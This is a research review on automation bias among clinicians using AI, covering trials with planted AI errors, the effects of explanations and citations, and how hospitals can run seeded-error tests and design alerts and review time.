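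Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, their leading diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
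|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with unaltered advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points on the reasoning score. It would be larger still among the physicians who read the advice.

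The trial had no unaided group, so part of the difference between the groups comes from help that the second group didn't get. It also had no untrained physicians, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The results therefore show that 20 hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to the AI's errors. They don't show that the training was useless, because untrained doctors might have lost more points.

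The model's age matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors and were studying the doctors. In a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning signals raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Earlier experiments with radiologists

Before language models, most of this research used medical images. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

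| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which in practice would lead to needless tests. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in accuracy came from wrong suggestions doing harm and how much from correct ones helping.

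A newer experiment includes the missing comparison and studies the error that should worry hospitals most, a cancer that the AI doesn't flag. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the examinations and raised a false alarm in another 14.

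On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers fixing on these images less often and for less time, which suggests that they searched less when no mark prompted them to. The study had only ten readers, but they were specialists who could find most of these cancers unaided.

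Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of scans for weak, bulging arteries in the brain. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI, which sometimes flagged a harmless feature as an aneurysm. In those false-alarm cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are safe. False alarms are also easier for experts to catch than misses, because a false alarm marks a spot they can examine.

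### Wrong replies to patients

Checking a drafted reply is closer to what many doctors now do with AI than reading a mammogram rigged for a study. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, but no real patient was waiting for a reply.

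In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed on average two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts, even though they had the whole text in front of them and nearly one draft in four was wrong. At least 13 physicians missed each erroneous draft, and only one corrected all four.

The physicians' opinions of the drafts did not reflect how well they had checked them. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. A hospital relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that the system was working.

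Clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used, so fewer errors may get through than Biro's figures suggest. But a doctor can edit a draft without checking it thoroughly. She can cut a long reply by half, improve its tone and still leave in the wrong dose. Many of the studies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* count edits, but edit counts can't detect this kind of missed error.

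Asking clinicians how sceptical they are of AI doesn't seem to show whether they will catch its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians gave more doses of an effective drug to simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. They then judged the drug more effective in those patients. Most did this regardless of their opinion of AI in general or how reliable they thought this system was.

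Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found something similar among 185 medical students, who are not yet clinicians. A chatbot improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated it as more influential than other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their diagnoses had improved.

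### Explanations and persuasive advice

In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which used written cases of hospital patients, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased AI model's errors. Many people expect explanations to solve this problem because they think a doctor who can see the AI's reasoning will notice when it is bad. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a normal model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

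According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations highlighted the irrelevant features the biased model was using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Doctors had the information they needed to reject the advice on their screens, but it didn't lead them to do so. This is a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, which exempts software partly because a professional can review the basis of its advice.

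Other studies of highlighted images have conflicting results. Enrico Cassano and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the AI gave deliberately incorrect answers without explanation, the radiologists followed it 36% of the time, and highlighting the area behind its decision roughly halved that, according to a summary by Human-AI Coevolution. A trial described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a much smaller benefit from highlighting. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighting raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

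The conflict may arise because doctors can check some highlighted features more easily than others. A breast radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether anything is there. A doctor who sees low bone density highlighted has to work out what the model was doing and why that makes its diagnosis unreliable.

#### Citations that seem to support the answer

Language models can support their answers with arguments and cited sources, not just by highlighting part of an image. The best evidence on how this affects doctors comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering questions about skin disease. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They answered alone first, then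 saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The problem appears in cases where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor thought a source supported CORA | Doctor thought no source did |
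|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one, but they almost always resisted a wrong answer when the sources looked irrelevant.

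It was reasonable for the doctors to use the sources this way. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Although the sources sometimes misled the doctors, telling them to ignore citations would probably make their decisions worse.

The table also doesn't prove that citations caused the bad switches. A doctor who already finds a wrong answer tempting may read an ambiguous source as supporting it, even though Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge the answer and the source separately. To settle this, a study would have to randomly attach convincing and unconvincing sources to the same wrong answers. The 35% in the bottom row comes from only 48 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

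Two other studies with physicians had similar results. According to *AI Consilium*, Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged an AI that visibly used tools to reach its answer. They trusted a wrong output in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in only five. They still made fewer of these mistakes overall than with the same model working without tools, so showing the work seems to have helped on balance.

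#### Confident wording

None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluent language. Unlike a citation, confident phrasing gives the doctor no evidence. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse but found no study that tests this directly. Researchers could easily run one by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis in confident wording, in hesitant wording or as a bare label, and counting how many accept each version.

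So far, the evidence from clinicians is self-reported. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee family doctors in Germany, some trainees said that fluent, plausible answers were a source of bias. Three said that a model had come close to influencing them strongly in a particular case. One said they "would never simply adopt it". That may be true, but Biro's physicians might have said the same about themselves.

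The style of an explanation does affect trust among people without medical expertise. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts each saw one of three types of explanation. They trusted the AI most when it showed how an image would have to change to get a different result. The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted wrong advice, and its results may not carry over to doctors.

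Bad advice from people can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary trust in a colleague who sounds competent.

### Studies that found little bias

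In four of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians seldom changed a correct diagnosis to match the AI's wrong one. They had recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which probably made them harder to sway than the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who saw the AI's suggestion from the start.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients that also offers some reassurance. The researchers compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch its errors, because the researchers didn't plant any, and the notes would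 look equally similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a tool in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians lost confidence in the tool when some of its answers didn't fit the case, and then disregarded many recommendations that would have helped. Because someone who rejects everything the AI produces catches every error, a seeded-error test that didn't count rejections of good advice would have given these clinicians excellent marks.

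### What a test can't show

Planted errors have to be common, or the experiment would take months. In the studies above, errors were far more common than would be acceptable in a product used by a hospital.

| Study | AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 in the group with errors (50%) |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%) |
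| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 (22%) |

It isn't clear which way the high error rate in these experiments distorts the results. A doctor who notices two bad suggestions in her first ten will start checking the rest, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so catch rates at work could be lower than the published ones. But because the experiments include so many wrong outputs, the total damage is much greater than it would be in a clinic where the AI errs once in a hundred cases.

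*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* provides some evidence that people behave differently in a test. Radiologists working without AI read a set of old mammograms that contained many more cancers than usual. They found a markedly larger share of the cancers than the original screening had, and raised markedly more false alarms, presumably because they expected to find cancer and called more of what they saw suspicious. A catch rate measured on such a set wouldn't describe how the same radiologists perform in routine screening.

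Doctors may be less careful in these experiments because no patient can be harmed. Written cases also remove some of the ways doctors catch errors, such as asking the patient another question, noticing that he looks too well for the diagnosis or phoning the pharmacist. Annie's false diabetes diagnosis came to light when a nurse asked the patient about it, which would be impossible in a test based on a written summary.

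Most of the samples are also small, from six radiologists to a few dozen physicians, and several studies recruited in only one country. The experiments show that trained and experienced clinicians can miss errors they are capable of finding, but a hospital can't use the figures as estimates for its own clinicians, because each depends on the cases tested. Biro's 33%, for example, comes from four specific mistakes in a set of 18 drafts.

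### Running a test in one hospital

A hospital can measure its own catch rate fairly cheaply. Suppose it takes 200 AI-drafted discharge letters, plants an error in 20 of them and gives them all to its usual reviewers. If they correct 12 of the errors, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors, chance strongly affects the result.

The Wilson interval, which Cusacovich and colleagues also used, shows how large. For *n* planted errors and a share *p* caught, its 95% limits are:

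(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval is (0.696 ± 0.235)/1.192, or about 39% to 78%. The reviewers may catch anywhere from just under two in five errors to nearly four in five. The test rules out little more than an excellent review and a worthless one.

Planting more errors narrows the range, but slowly. The table assumes reviewers always catch 60% of the planted errors, one output in ten contains an error, and each review takes three minutes.

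| Planted errors | Outputs to review | 95% interval for the catch rate | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 39% to 78% | 10 hours |
| 50 | 500 | 46% to 72% | 25 hours |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50% to 69% | 50 hours |
| 200 | 2,000 | 53% to 67% | 100 hours |
| 400 | 4,000 | 55% to 65% | 200 hours |

About 100 planted errors is a reasonable target for most hospitals, since that is enough to estimate the share reviewers catch to within about ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many errors. The hospital could save time by planting 100 errors in only 400 outputs, but reviewers who find a mistake in every fourth letter will soon start checking more carefully than usual.

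The number of errors needed also depends on what the hospital wants to show. If it wants to be confident that reviewers catch at least 80% of errors, 20 are too few, because even catching 18 of them is compatible with a true rate of 70%. Catching 90 out of 100 gives a lower limit of about 83%, which is above the 80% target.

These intervals treat every error as a separate trial, which makes them too narrow when a few people review all the errors. If one careless doctor handles half the letters, the result mostly reflects her performance. Suppose ten reviewers each see ten of 100 errors, and the correlation between two results from the same reviewer is 0.1. Statisticians then divide the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 100 errors provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Twenty reviewers with five errors each would be better, because the divisor falls to 1.4 and the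 equivalent rises to about 71. A hospital also shouldn't use the test to grade individuals, because each sees too few errors. A doctor who catches six of her ten could have a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

**Choosing the errors.** The planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes, which the hospital can collect from complaints, corrections and its earlier checks. If it plants only absurd doses, the catch rate will be misleadingly high. At least half the errors should probably be omissions, such as an allergy or follow-up test that the letter fails to mention, because these are easy to overlook and often dangerous. The hospital should report the catch rate for omissions separately, because an overall rate of 60% could mean that reviewers caught all ten wrong statements but only two of ten omissions.

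Someone also has to check all 200 letters carefully beforehand, since the AI will have made some mistakes of its own. Otherwise a reviewer who corrects one of those mistakes would appear to have made a correct letter worse.

**Counting wrong overrides.** If reviewers introduce a mistake into nine of the other 180 letters, the wrong override rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. By the error formula, with that 5% rate and a 60% catch rate, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 8% of cases. A few reviewers should also write letters for some of the same patients without AI, so the hospital can see which mistakes they would have made anyway.

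### Keeping planted errors away from patients

The safest place for a test is a copy of the system with no connection to the pharmacy, the messaging service or the live record. The hospital can load the copy with invented patients or with closed cases that have the names removed. Then, if a letter somehow gets out, it can't change anyone's treatment.

The disadvantage is that reviewers know they are being tested and may read more carefully. The hospital can reduce this effect by running the test during normal working hours, with the usual screens, interruptions and number of letters per hour. A test in a quiet room with no time limit would measure reviewers' ability rather than their usual performance. The hospital can also tell staff that some letters will contain errors, but not how many.

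Mixing planted errors into the live queue would be more realistic, and hospitals that routinely run seeded checks have to do something like it. But it is also much riskier, because a false diagnosis in a real patient's record can mislead a nurse in another department before the test is over, even if the letter never goes out. Planted errors should therefore appear only in the records of invented patients.

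The live system also needs an automatic block that stops every planted output from being sent, filed or dispensed, whatever the reviewer clicks. Relying on a person to intercept them isn't enough, because that person could be ill or distracted, or could miss an error just as the reviewers might. The hospital should try the block with harmless outputs first and make sure that test cases never delay urgent cases involving real patients.

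Someone who isn't taking part in the test should keep a numbered list of the planted errors. At the end of each day, she checks every item against the system's log, confirms that the block worked, and deletes the invented records. If she planted 20 errors and can account for only 19, the hospital should stop the test and find the missing one before calculating a catch rate.

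## Designing a review that works

A hospital that tests its reviewers with planted errors may find that they miss half of the AI's mistakes, but it won't learn why from the test alone. The reviewers might not know where the tool tends to go wrong, or they might have only 20 seconds per case. Most of the likely causes fall under van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen's four conditions for oversight, which Duke Health lists as knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, gives their formal names: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

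Any hospital can claim to meet all four, so it should turn each one into a check that it could fail.

| Condition | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask each reviewer what patient data the AI can't see and which mistakes it makes most | Reviewers disagree, or describe an older version |
| Time | Divide the scheduled review time by the number of outputs on a busy day | The answer is shorter than a careful check takes |
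| Authority | Compare the steps needed to reject an output with the steps needed to accept it | Rejecting needs a supervisor's permission or hurts a productivity score |
| Ability to intervene | Reject a dummy order and see whether it stops | The pharmacy already has it |

Even a reviewer with full authority can come too late to change a decision. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool that checks its clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Other clinicians wrote their notes so late that the patient might already have the medicine. Penda moved the check earlier and coached clinicians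 to write their notes during the visit.

Yu would also let patients question an AI-assisted decision and ask for human review. This is a sensible backup, but it helps only patients who know that AI was involved and are well enough to object.

### AMIA's proposals

AMIA's *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools* sets out a minimum for proper oversight. Clinicians should be told about the tool's training data, design, intended use, limitations and risks. AMIA wants this information in a standard format, like the indications and contraindications on a drug label. It also asks for clinical validation, monitoring after launch, and explanations reviewed by humans, not only by a second AI.

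The drug-style label is a good idea, because a reviewer could see in a few lines that nobody has tested a tool on children. AMIA also wants a government programme to study the documentation and cognitive burden that AI creates. But its minimum doesn't include time for review, so a hospital could meet every item on the list and still give its reviewers 30 seconds per case.

AMIA is more convincing when it argues that "clinician checks output" isn't enough, because a clinician has so little information in any one encounter. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day can't notice that an AI's error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. AMIA therefore wants hospitals to have governance bodies with real authority over AI. It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning after launch, since their behaviour can change after reviewers have learned what to expect from them. It would put these requirements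 in federal law so that the rules for a tool don't vary by state.

### The time budget

Time is the easiest condition to check because it takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a practice gets 120 AI-drafted replies a day and a careful check takes 90 seconds (both numbers are invented). Checking them all takes three hours. If the rota allows one hour, the reviewer has 30 seconds per draft.

Thirty seconds is barely enough time to read an AI draft. The draft about a patient's knee and elbow pain, described earlier, was 103 words long, which takes 26 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. That leaves the reviewer four seconds to read the patient's message, look at the record and make any changes.

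She could divide the hour unevenly. If she gives the 20 riskiest drafts 90 seconds each, the other 100 get 18 seconds each. This is probably better than 30 seconds for everything, if someone can tell which drafts are risky. Or the practice could use AI for only 40 messages. She would then have 90 seconds to check each draft properly, but staff would have to write the other 80 replies themselves.

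The time allowed for each check also affects how much time the tool saves. If writing a reply from scratch takes two minutes, 120 replies take four hours. With careful checks, the AI saves one of those hours. With 30-second checks it appears to save three, but the extra two come from checking less carefully. A hospital that buys the tool expecting to save three hours has already decided, perhaps without noticing, that review will be superficial.

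If a hospital allots 90 seconds to review each draft, it should base that figure on a measurement. It can have reviewers check drafts with planted errors at several speeds and see where the catch rate starts to fall. It should also plan for busy days. Three hours of review time covers 120 drafts at 90 seconds each, but if 180 arrive on a Monday, it allows only 60 seconds each.

### Who judges first

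Even with time to think, a reviewer may not judge independently, because the AI's answer may already have shaped what they look for. Many people therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer, and it supports that advice less than one might expect.

Clinicians who saw the AI first scored three points higher overall than those who answered first, but the trial was too small to confirm the difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions most likely to affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688, although that difference could be due to chance.

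However, the researchers didn't plant any errors, and early advice from a model that is usually right tends to help. The trial can't show how the AI-first group would have coped with a model that was often wrong, and the mammogram readers who saw wrong suggestions from the start did badly.

Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's has the opposite weakness. Clinicians did this in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, and where the AI was more accurate than they were, they kept wrong diagnoses far more often than they gave up correct ones. Committing first therefore probably makes clinicians more likely both to catch the AI's errors and to override it when it is right.

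Which effect matters more depends on how good the AI is. Suppose clinicians who commit first catch 80% of the AI's errors and wrongly override 10% of its correct outputs, while those who see the AI first catch 40% and wrongly override 2%. These rates are invented, and the earlier error formula gives the share of cases that end up wrong:

| AI's error rate | Clinician commits first | AI speaks first |
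|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| 16.7% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 30% | 13.0% | 19.4% |

On these numbers, committing first is better only if the AI is wrong in more than one case in six. Committing first therefore suits a new or weak tool, or a task where the AI's errors do far more harm than the clinician's. When the AI drafts letters, a doctor who committed fully would have to write the letter herself, but she could still commit to part of the answer, such as by entering the dose she expects before she sees the draft.

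The AI's answer also has to be independent of the clinician's. When clinicians answered first, the model's recommended next steps included all of theirs in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when the AI went first, even though the model had instructions to ignore the clinician's input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this influence can make the AI's recommendations better or worse. To prevent it, ordinary software should send only the case to the model, store the answer and reveal it after the clinician has committed to one. Relying on the model to manage the sequence is risky, because in 10% of the cases where the clinician went first, it left out the comparison of the two opinions that it was supposed to show.

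### AI as a critic

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles. A clinician makes the decision, and the AI checks it and interrupts only if it finds a serious problem. This makes sense given Bainbridge's complaint about automation, because the machine does the tedious monitoring. But the clinician still does all the work, so a hospital shouldn't expect the tool to save time.

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. An early version of AI Consult gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for advice the clinician can open or ignore, and a red pop-up for a safety-critical problem.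 The clinician must acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics in early 2025, after Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half its clinicians. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

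The raters judged the written record, which is a weakness. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and a fuller note can look like better care even if the patient gets the same treatment. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stronger method at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan and could revise it after AI feedback. On-site physicians then saw the same patients and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

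#### The randomised follow-up

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, examined the larger question of whether Penda's patients got better. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, favouring the AI group, but its 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

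Experts again rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But the groups didn't differ detectably in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, at least in clinics that already audit their care as Penda does, but it doesn't rule out a small one. It also had far too few patients to measure rare cases in which the AI harmed or saved someone. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths.

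Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which she says she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A case like this hardly changes a 14-day average, even though it matters enormously to the family.

### Warnings that clinicians ignore

An AI critic is useless if clinicians ignore it, which nearly happened at Penda. At the start, 35–40% of visits in the AI group ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same rate as in the control group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. Clinicians in the AI group had to click to acknowledge each red pop-up, so requiring a click evidently isn't enough to make them reconsider.

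Penda made the tool faster, because some alerts had been arriving after clinicians had made their decisions. It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the first month and 13% afterwards. This suggests that the coaching mattered, although the tool was improving at the same time.

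The randomised trial added no incentives or enforcement, and it shows what clinicians did with alerts in that setting. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| AI's advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
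| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Experts considered the clinician's response justified | 28.4% |

The experts called 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the 716, therefore, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. A hospital that counted only outright rejections would have missed most of the unjustified responses.

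However, clinicians are sometimes right to reject a warning. Alerts in hospital prescribing systems, for example, are often irrelevant to the patient. At Penda, most of the red alerts were sound, so clinicians who ignored them usually missed useful advice. An override rate means little until someone has checked a sample of the warnings for accuracy and relevance.

#### How alerts teach dismissal

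Suppose a prescribing system shows a doctor 50 warnings in a shift and one of them matters. If she dismisses all 50, she is right 49 times. Reading each for ten seconds would take more than eight minutes, and she would nearly always find nothing important. The one mistake may harm a patient days later on another ward, so she may never hear about it. By the end of the month, she has dismissed a great many warnings and almost never learned that dismissing one was a mistake.

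Penda's developers ran into this problem during testing. Red alerts appeared whenever a patient's history lacked details the clinics didn't routinely record. The AI also called for tests the clinics couldn't do. At one point, acknowledging one alert triggered another check before the clinician had finished typing, which could cause a series of pointless pop-ups. Penda relaxed the threshold for incomplete histories but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them.

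The opposite mistake is to treat compliance as the goal. By the end of Penda's 2025 study, the 10% of clinicians with the fewest unresolved alerts had none. They may have been excellent clinicians, or they may have followed every alert. About 4% of the red alerts in the later trial gave unsafe or inappropriate advice, so a target of zero unresolved alerts would reward clinicians for following that advice too. A better target is the share of clinicians' responses to alerts that independent reviewers consider justified.

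### Confidence signals

Many of these problems would be smaller if the AI could mark the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a trial posted in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians who had trained to use AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

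Half the physicians also got two nudges, which are changes to the display that steer attention without restricting choices. The first was an accuracy anchor, which showed how often ChatGPT had been right on standard medical tests. The second showed a confidence score for each recommendation as a percentage and a traffic light. According to the trial's registered plan, three models from different companies would rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the ratings. The light was red if the score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

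The nudged group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudges are one of the few remedies for automation bias supported by a randomised trial, and a hospital could add them to an existing tool fairly cheaply. But the interval is wide, and because physicians got both nudges together, the trial can't show whether the anchor had any effect.

The traffic light probably also performed better in this test than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the errors and the models were judging mistakes that ChatGPT hadn't made by itself. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, may accept them as correct. The other two might catch some of them, but different models can miss the same errors.

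Errors in the trial were also unusually common. Suppose an AI is wrong in ten of 1,000 cases, and the light turns red for eight of those ten and for 5% of the correct outputs. Reviewers would see about 58 red lights, and only eight of them, about one in seven, would mark a real error. The light might still be worth having, but that many false alarms can lead to alert fatigue.

#### Silence and green lights

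Another approach is to hide the AI's uncertain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Among the 78 who had used decision support before, seeing every AI prediction lowered accuracy by 9 points compared with working alone, and hiding the uncertain ones restored it.

The other 181 lost 12 points with the AI and recovered only 3 when it withheld uncertain predictions. Their rate of missed cases was also 13 points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 2 points higher for the experienced group. They may have read the missing prediction as an all-clear. A display that says "no prediction: check this case yourself" might prevent that misunderstanding, but a hospital would have to test it. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how users react to both wrong and withheld advice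 before a tool goes live.

Penda's data show why an all-clear needs so much care. The table gives the share of visits in which physicians found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the AI's final colour:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |

The AI's colour ratings were informative for diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Even for treatment, the raters found an error in a third of the plans that the AI rated green. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, Penda's green tick is best understood as a sign that the tool has run. Penda added it because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

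### Explanations

Explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, but some formats may work better than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

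| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the AI's first answer | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

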